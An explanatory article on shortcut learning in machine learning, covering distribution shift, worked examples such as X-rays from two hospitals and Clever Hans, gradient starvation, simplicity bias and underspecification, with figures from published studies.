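# Learned shortcuts in deployed AI: why their failures are hard to foresee and how stress tests expose them

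## What is a learned shortcut, and when does it make a system fail?

A learned shortcut is a decision rule that an AI system acquires in training and that works on data like the training data, but fails when conditions change in ways the intended rule would handle. The usual illustration is a program that recognises cows in photographs. If nearly every cow in its training pictures stands on grass, detecting grass works almost as well as detecting cows, and a program that has learned to detect grass will miss a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected failures of this kind from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software. They argued that these were all the same problem, which separate research communities had been describing under different names.

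A cue is any property of an input that a model can use. The intended rule is the rule the designers wanted the model to learn, and the cues that belong to it are intended cues. In identifying a cow, the animal's shape is an intended cue, while grass is a shortcut cue.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

Most of these systems learn from examples. Designers collect inputs, such as chest X-rays, and label each one with the answer they want ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures with a loss function how wrong its answers are, adjusts the numbers so that the average loss falls, and repeats. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this average stands in for the expected loss over the whole population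 the examples came from, which nobody can compute. The loss depends only on whether answers match labels, so any cue that helps them match will lower it, even if the cue has nothing to do with the lungs.

A flexible enough model can memorise its training examples, so designers test it on examples it has not seen. They set some of the data aside at random before training and run the finished model on that part. Most published comparisons between models rest on this held-out test. In the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, L(y, f(x)) is the loss when the model answers f(x) and the truth is y. The aim is to estimate the average of L over all future pairs (x, y), weighted by how often each occurs; those frequencies are the distribution of the data. The average loss on the held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of that figure if the future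 pairs come from the same distribution. According to the notes, this assumption is usually wrong, because the world changes. Held-out tests have been better at ranking models than at predicting their scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the order of popular image models carried over well from one dataset to another, while their accuracy figures did not.

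A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. The mix of inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. The share of each label may change, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Or the definitions of the labels may change, as diagnostic criteria in psychiatry do. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students for comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and a test on held-out samples from the same groups would also have shown near-perfect accuracy.

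A model can fail after a shift without having learned a shortcut. If everyone agreed to call cats "dogs", every model would fail, including one that recognised cats as its designers intended. This is why the definition refers to changes under which the intended rule would still work.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

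Decision rules fall into four nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also pass the held-out test. The fourth contains only the intended rule. A shortcut is any rule in the third set other than the intended one.

| Rule for "star" | Fits the training pictures | Passes the held-out test | Survives a change of position and size |
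|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel is present | No | No | No |
| The picture matches a memorised star | Yes | No | No |
| There are many white pixels (stars are larger) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The object is at top right or bottom left | Yes | Yes | No |
| The object has the shape of a star | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three rules give the same answers on any data that keeps the original arrangement. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the right answer, either. People sort such pictures by shape, but the network had no access to that fact. Researchers use the term underspecification for the general situation in which one training procedure can return many models that score alike on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. A model's design can rule out some shortcuts. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same filters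 all over the picture.

### Two hospitals

Real shortcuts are seldom as complete as the one in the toy example, but even a weak one can score reasonably well on ordinary performance measures. Suppose two hospitals each send a developer 1,000 chest X-rays, and 400 of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 40 at hospital B. Each hospital's equipment leaves a different small mark in the corner of the image. Suppose also that a model has learned to read only this mark, so it answers "ill" for every X-ray from A and "healthy" for every X-ray from B.

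It is right about the 400 ill patients at A and the 960 healthy ones at B, which makes 1,360 out of 2,000, or 68%. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, is 400 out of 440, or 91%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 960 out of 1,560, or 62%. (Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a model that called everybody healthy would be right 78% of the time and catch nobody.)

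Medical studies therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The two hospitals have 440 ill and 1,560 healthy patients, which makes 440 × 1,560 = 686,400 pairs. In 384,000 of them the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 278,400 both patients come from the same hospital and tie. The model ranks the other 24,000 in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (384,000 + 139,200) / 686,400, or 0.76, although the model uses no information about the lungs. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

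These figures are invented, but real ones can be more extreme. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that ranking X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Next, let the rates of illness change while the lungs, the machines and the marks stay as they were.

| Ill patients at A and B | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pooled AUC |
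|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 40 (as in training) | 68% | 91% | 62% | 0.76 |
| 220 and 220 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 40 and 400 | 32% | 9% | 38% | 0.24 |

A model that read the lungs equally well at both hospitals would score the same in all three rows. The mark-reading model's accuracy drops to chance when the mark is no longer correlated with illness, and falls far below chance when the correlation reverses. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the same pattern in classifiers generally, with accuracy that is good on average but no better than chance on cases where the correlation is missing or reversed.

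### What makes a cue a shortcut cue

Both the hospital mark and a shadow on the lung predict pneumonia in the training data, so predictive power alone cannot distinguish a shortcut cue from an intended one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) distinguishes them by comparing training with use. In training, the shortcut cue s adds information about the label y beyond what the intended cue c provides, so P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c). In use, s adds no information, and the two probabilities are equal.

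A faint shadow that is twice as common in ill patients as in healthy ones doubles the odds of illness. At hospital A, it raises the odds from 400:600 to 800:600, a probability of 57%. At hospital B, it raises them from 40:960 to 80:960, a probability of about 8%. The right answer for the same shadow should therefore depend on the mark. If both hospitals later have the same rate of illness, the shadow means the same thing at both and the mark adds no information.

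A model that does this is using base rates, as a sensible doctor would. The cue lowers the loss in training because it carries real information, which stays useful as long as the rates hold. But the designers wanted a detector of pneumonia, and the cue only reflects how common pneumonia was at two hospitals when the data was collected.

Tanaka and colleagues' own example is unusually clear because they know that the right answer has not changed. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a given optimisation problem. The algorithms only check which of two values is larger, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order does not change how the algorithms behave. A model trained on 59 numerical descriptions of each problem had an R² (the share of variation in the target that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original test problems, but 0.23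 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to descriptions that the stretching does not change, scored 0.45 on both.

This definition is too narrow, though. In the stars-and-moons pictures, shape fully determines the label, so position adds no further information and would not count as a shortcut cue, although it plainly is one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on verbal instructions, requires only that an irrelevant visual cue be correlated with the task in training. It defines a shortcut as a policy that follows the cue instead of the instruction. To test for one, the experimenter gives the instruction for task A in a scene with the cue that accompanied task B in training.

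Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three existing definitions: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. They add their own definition, which compares two features on pairs of examples where one feature differs and the other does not. This definition seems too broad for diagnosis, because they prove that, if some feature always gives the right answer, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature relative to that feature. Testers can check the first definition most directly, because it depends on how a model behaves under a specified change in the data.

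### Clever Hans

A horse named Hans learned the best-known shortcut outside computing. In Berlin in 1904, he answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his hoof. He answered strangers as well as his owner, Mr von Osten. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew horse training, found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes how he solved the case.

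Pfungst first had people ask questions to which they did not know the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% if not. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, which they did without knowing it when the count reached the right number. As a final check, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

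The rule "tap until the head goes up" gives the right answer whenever the questioner knows it, and before Pfungst's investigation hardly anyone had deliberately tested Hans with a questioner who didn't. Machine learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) uses "Clever Hans effect" for strong performance that comes from unintended features correlated with the labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an image classifier that recognised horses by relying on a copyright tag that many of the horse pictures carried.

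### Overfitting, random error and the delay before harm

Held-out tests exist largely to catch overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples. Those accidents do not recur in the held-out examples, so the model scores lower there than on the training data. The tests miss a shortcut because its cue appears in both sets. A random split of the hospital data puts A's marks in both, and the mark-reading rule scores about 68% on each. Collecting more data of the same kind, a common remedy for overfitting, does not remove the shortcut.

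Shortcut errors also differ from random errors, such as those caused by blurred pictures or careless labels. Random errors are scattered across the cases, so a test on similar data gives a fair idea of how many to expect. A shortcut's errors depend on its cue. In the example, all 600 false alarms are at A and all 40 missed patients are at B. The number of errors can therefore jump when the cue changes, and this jump can't be predicted from the earlier error rate.

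Until then, relying on the cue does not lower the usual scores, and it can look like progress. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to only the "happy" clips in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so someone choosing between the two models on those numbers would have picked the one that relied on coughs. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a diagram of two models. The model that fits the training data perfectly gets every test point wrong after the shortcut cue reverses, while the one that gets two training points wrong gets every test point right.

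A model can cause harm that its overall scores don't show. From its first day in use, the mark-reading model misses all 40 ill patients at hospital B, yet its pooled sensitivity is 91%. The zero sensitivity at hospital B shows up only when that hospital's patients are counted separately.

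## Why does training settle on a shortcut when the intended rule would also work?

Shape and position both fitted every training picture of stars and moons, so the loss could not distinguish between the two rules. The network must therefore have learned position because of how training arrives at a rule, and a model with only two weights is enough to show much of how this happens.

### Two perfect cues of different strength

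Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended cue equals y and the shortcut cue equals 3y, so either one determines the label, but the shortcut cue is three times as strong. The model's score is w₁ times the intended cue plus w₂ times the shortcut cue, and its answer is the score's sign. The margin m is the score times y, which is positive when the answer is right and equals w₁ + 3w₂ for every example.

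Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, this is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight grows. With learning rate (step size) η and g = 1/(1 + e^m), one step adds ηg to w₁ and 3ηg to w₂.

If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3. The shortcut cue's share of the score is larger than its share of the weights, because its greater strength increases both its weight and the value that weight multiplies. It contributes 3w₂ = 9w₁, or nine tenths of the total.

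| Margin m | Push g | Intended weight w₁ | Shortcut weight w₂ | Margin if the shortcut cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1 | 3 | −8 |

Once the margin reaches 5, the loss is close to zero and each step is about 75 times smaller than the first. By then the intended cue has a weight of only 0.5, whereas without the shortcut cue it would have needed a weight of 5 to get the same margin. If the shortcut cue now reverses, the score has the wrong sign for every example, even though the intended cue is intact and still has some weight.

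### Gradient starvation

The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a general definition, in which one cue starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The example above fits this definition. If training stops at a margin of 5, the intended cue's weight is 5 when it is alone, 2.5 beside a cue of equal strength and 0.5 beside a cue of strength 3.

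Pezeshki and colleagues proved that cross-entropy produces this effect when two cues differ in strength and the same examples contain both. Their proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks. They also showed the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary along their shape. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. It still did not learn the curved boundary when they tried longer training, dropout, weight decay, a different architecture or a different optimiser.

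Starvation is not always harmful. If the dominant cue goes on working after deployment, ignoring the weaker ones can protect the model from overfitting.

### Predictivity and availability

"Strength" in these accounts mixes two properties that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) set out to separate in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input, which depends on factors such as the cue's size and the computation needed to decode it.

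In one study, researchers generated data with two noisy cues. The intended cue gave the right label 90% of the time. They varied the shortcut cue's accuracy between 50% and 90% and amplified it by up to 64 times relative to the intended cue. Even the best possible classifier would make some use of a second noisy cue, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier would. When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the intended cue.

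The bias also depended on architecture. It was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones, which were nearly unbiased. In the worked example, however, a linear model took nine tenths of its score from the stronger cue. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' cues were imperfect. With imperfect cues, there is one best set of weights, and amplifying a cue only reduces the weight it needs. When the cues are perfect, infinitely many sets of weights get every example right, and the strengths of the cues determine which set gradient descent approaches.

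Availability also matters in images. A standard image network relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. In bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on images where the background was typical of a different label from the bird's.

### Simplicity bias

Some cues are harder to extract because the rule for using them is more complicated. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as accurately as that cue allows. A cue that is high for one label and low for the other needs one piece, while a cue whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the labels needs four.

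Researchers trained networks on data with one simple cue and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all the complex cues had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Four well-known image architectures showed the same pattern on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. They used only the digit, although one of them could identify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone.

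Preferring a simple cue can lower accuracy even on familiar data. In another experiment, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and every complex cue was always right. The networks still used the simple cue and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed that cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex cues and scored 100%. These datasets were built to make the effect visible, and real cues seldom differ so neatly. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias more generally and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

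A cue from outside the intended rule does no harm if it is harder to learn than the intended cue. Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, showed this with images made of two stacked pictures. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the intended cue, and the upper picture also matched the label perfectly. They then blanked out the upper picture. Accuracy stayed at 99% if it had shown an aeroplane or a car, which are harder to tell apart than the clothes, but fell to 51%, about the level of guessing, if it had shown a digit, which is easier. They ranked difficulty by how many of a network's layers it took to settle on an answer. In their experiments, they could detect a shortcut within two passes through the training data because an unusual number of answers settled in the early layers.

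### Why exceptions may not correct the rule

So far the shortcut cue has mostly been perfect in training. Real shortcut cues usually have exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. These ought to push the model towards the intended rule, and in the two-weight model they do. If the shortcut cue is wrong in 10% of examples, its weight at first grows 2.4 times as fast as the intended weight. It later settles near 0.37 while the intended weight keeps growing, and the model eventually gets every exception right.

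Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed how this correction can fail. They studied tasks where the intended cue determines the label and the shortcut cue adds no information. The common explanation of shortcuts, that they carry extra information in training as the hospital mark did, therefore doesn't apply to these tasks. Each of their 1,000 training examples had an intended cue of strength 1, a shortcut cue of strength 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise values. In the test data, the shortcut cue was right only 10% of the time. A linear model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

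The model had memorised the exceptions. When a linear model can fit its training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The intended cue alone would need a weight of 1. The shortcut cue needs a weight of only 0.1 to fit the 900 or so ordinary examples, and small weights on the noise can fit the exceptions. The contributions of these noise weights add up on the exceptions and largely cancel out on the other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that this mixture has smaller weights overall than any rule that gives more weight to the intended cue, provided that the shortcut cue is strong enough, the exceptions are few and there is enough noise to fit. New exceptions have different noise, so the memorised weights don't help, and the model classified only about 30% of them correctly.

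Puli and colleagues attribute such failures to the loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins on the easy examples. Many researchers had blamed models with more weights than training examples, but this model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Puli and colleagues also proved that a linear model with equal margins on all of these training examples must ignore the shortcut cue. The result holds only because the training data include the exceptions. In the first worked example, every margin was equal and the shortcut cue still dominated.

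### What newer work says about early training

Training can also favour a shortcut when the network has nothing to memorise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a small nonlinear network trained on fresh examples at every step. The intended rule checks whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut uses a third input that usually agrees with the label. The network's reliance on both initially grows exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the shortcut gives most examples a comfortable margin, it suppresses the growth of the intended rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions as the number of inputs grows.

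In the paper's simulations with more exceptions, the network later learned the intended rule, but some of its neurons kept the shortcut. An idealised version with one neuron illustrates the delay. If λ is the share of exceptions, the intended cue grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that a frequent and strong shortcut cue is learned first.

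In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how reliance on a cue changes with the cue's reliability. They laid ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then trained simple classifiers on several fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks.

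| Texture matches object in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when texture and object conflict | Answers that follow the texture in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 25% | 72% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 84% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 86% |

The accuracy that developers normally see rises with each row of the table, while accuracy on conflicting pictures falls, mostly in the last step, when the exceptions disappear. Blurring the pictures did not help as long as the texture was still enough to predict the label.

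Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, and their results are evidence that early training does not settle whether a network will rely on a shortcut. Networks that started with an uninformative texture scored 31% on conflicting pictures, compared with 9% for networks that started with a 75% match. But after a single pass through data with a highly predictive texture, the better group fell to 5%, and after 48 passes every group was at zero.

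### The optimiser and the learning rate

Plain gradient descent takes larger steps for stronger cues. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In Adam's simplest form, every weight moves by the same amount. In the two-cue example, this would make the weights equal and reduce the shortcut cue's share of the score from nine tenths to three quarters, though reversing that cue would still make every answer wrong. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with Adam used a richer set of cues than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Adam also did better on six benchmark datasets with shortcut cues.

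A bias towards the strongest cue helps when that cue is the intended one. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns cues at a similar pace instead of one by one from the strongest down. The training images were handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger cue, and stochastic gradient descent relied on shape for longer than Muon did. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better.

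The learning rate also matters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger steps reduced reliance on shortcut cues across many datasets and architectures. They explain this by the same factor g that causes starvation. Large steps quickly make a model's scores extreme. An ordinary example with a margin of 5 then has a push of 0.0067, while an exception with a margin of −5 has a push of 0.993, about 148 times as much. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate a training step and reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. With small steps, the model has time to memorise the exceptions instead. As evidence, they report that models whose loss was at some point most dominated by exceptions also tended to do best on test data without the shortcut.

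### Would more data help?

In the worked example, more data of the same kind changes nothing if the shortcut cue is perfect. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so the average push is the same for ten examples as for ten million. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough data to learn the complex cues but did not use them. The analysis of the XOR network shows a similar result when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. With the shortcut cue present, the network fails to learn the intended rule from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough.

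More data can help when it brings more exceptions to the shortcut. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, ten times as many examples would include about 1,000 exceptions instead of 100, and the model could not fit them all using 298 noise values. A large network can memorise far more, so it might need many more exceptions.

Changing the mix of training examples, without adding more, can lead a network to use a cue it had ignored. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained small networks on images with two cues that each identified the class perfectly, a scatter of pixels and a combination of symbols. The networks scored 96% on the scatter alone and 33% on the symbols alone, which is chance for three classes. When the researchers made the scatter misleading in 23% of the training images, keeping the total number the same,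 accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85%.

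## Why can designers not tell in advance which shortcut a model will learn?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers planted the shortcut cue themselves, so they knew where to look for it. Designers of a real system start with data in which many cues may predict the label, and the score on held-out data does not show which ones the model uses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model with a good score may still follow the wrong rule.

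### Structural conflict and underspecification

One reason is that the training data can conflict with the intended use, so that a model needs the shortcut to get the best possible held-out score. In the example of the two hospitals, pneumonia was much more common at hospital A, so a model that combines the hospital's mark with the signs in the lungs has a lower expected loss than one that ignores the mark. Retraining won't help, because every well-trained copy will use the mark. A designer who knows that the hospitals had different rates of illness can foresee this.

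The other reason is underspecification, in which the intended rule would score as well as any other, but so would many rules that the designers don't want. A training pipeline (the model's design, the data and the training procedure) is underspecified if it could return many different rules whose expected loss, on data like the training data, is close to the lowest that training can reach. All of these rules pass the held-out test because it only estimates that loss. Which one the designers get depends on details that they choose for convenience or leave to chance, such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

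D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease early in the epidemic, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. At first, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D individually. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.2 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2. The share of the population infected at the peak is 15% with the first pair and 1.5% with the second. In the researchers' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

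Two checks help distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification. The first is to retrain the model and compare the copies, which should share the same defect if there is a structural conflict and differ if the problem is underspecification. The second is to force the model to follow the intended rule, which should lower its held-out score if there is a structural conflict but have little effect on the score if the problem is underspecification.

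*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind of check. The researchers predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer. A neural network and a model built from decision trees, trained on the same data, gave very different curves of survival against cancer stage. Clinicians expect survival to fall steadily with stage when everything else about the patient is the same, but neither curve did so. When the researchers forced the decision-tree model to respect such expectations, it performed as well as before, so the implausible curve had not been necessary for a good score.

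Comparing retrained copies can miss a shortcut, though, because every copy may learn the same one, as Shah and colleagues' networks did with the simple cue. The copies may then agree on wrong answers.

### Identical training, different models

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by retraining models with small changes and comparing the results. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model that had first learned from about 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on artificially damaged ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

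| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger model: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.11 points) | 86.2% (0.09 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

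The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. There, the range within two standard deviations of the mean was about 15% to 25%. A copy's held-out accuracy barely predicted how well it would do on the damaged pictures. The larger model did better on every test, but its copies still differed.

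Models with equal scores can also give different answers. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and about 51% of those in ObjectNet.

The same thing happened with medical images. The researchers made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera type had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new type. The evidence from a classifier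 of skin conditions was weaker. Its accuracy within some skin types varied from copy to copy, but only one skin type showed variation that was unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers called this result exploratory.

Underspecification occurs in linear models as well as neural networks. A polygenic risk score, for example, is usually a linear model that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers often group them and keep one from each group. Which one they keep hardly matters in the population that supplied the data, even if it only accompanies the variant that has the effect. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye from mostly British data, each with a different selection of variants. The scores performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more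 on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For people from other backgrounds, choosing the score that did best on British people was therefore only slightly better than choosing one at random.

Another experiment used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The 15 models differed in their random seeds and type of network unit. The researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between models widened. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions in different cases. Yet a model trained without the time stamps scored as well on the held-out test as the original, so relying on the time of day was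 not necessary to reach that score.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, five times from scratch and adapted each version to a task 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 resulting models agreed well with people's, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They compared the difference between the two ratings with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and it was only weakly related to accuracy on the task. Part of the variation came from BERT's original training, so a company that adapts somebody else's model may inherit its reliance on a shortcut.

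These experiments probably underestimate the problem, since they mostly varied the seed. Designers also choose the learning rate, the optimiser and many other settings, and the previous section showed that such choices can affect which cues a model learns.

### When a better score does carry over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported results in *Accuracy on the Line* that seem at first to conflict with these findings. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy before and after a distribution shift. Accuracy usually fell, but by a predictable amount. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on a newly collected version almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models. For satellite images taken some years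 after the training images, the R² was 0.984. Changing the amount of training data or the training time changed both accuracies but seldom the relationship between them.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from which models each study compared. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with nearly equal held-out scores, which left almost no differences in score to predict from. Both results can hold for the same task, so a held-out score may be useful for choosing between a weak model and a strong one but not for choosing among several strong ones.

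Miller and colleagues also offered a theory of why the lines occur. In their mathematical model, each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ, and moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the accuracies before and after the shift then satisfy

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before),

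where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If α/γ is 0.7, accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% fall to about 82%, 88% and 95%, so the order of the models stays the same. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given classifier relies on, so the shift does not single out any of them.

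When a shortcut cue reverses, the shift is no longer random in this sense, because it lies along a direction that some models rely on and others don't. D'Amour and colleagues analysed an extreme case with two simple networks whose random first layers differed. The networks had the same expected error on familiar data, but a small shift chosen to harm one of them tripled its error and hardly affected the other.

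### Where the relation breaks down or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this relation. Adding plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs weakened it to an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs gave an R² of 0.93, as their theory predicts. The most striking exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital.

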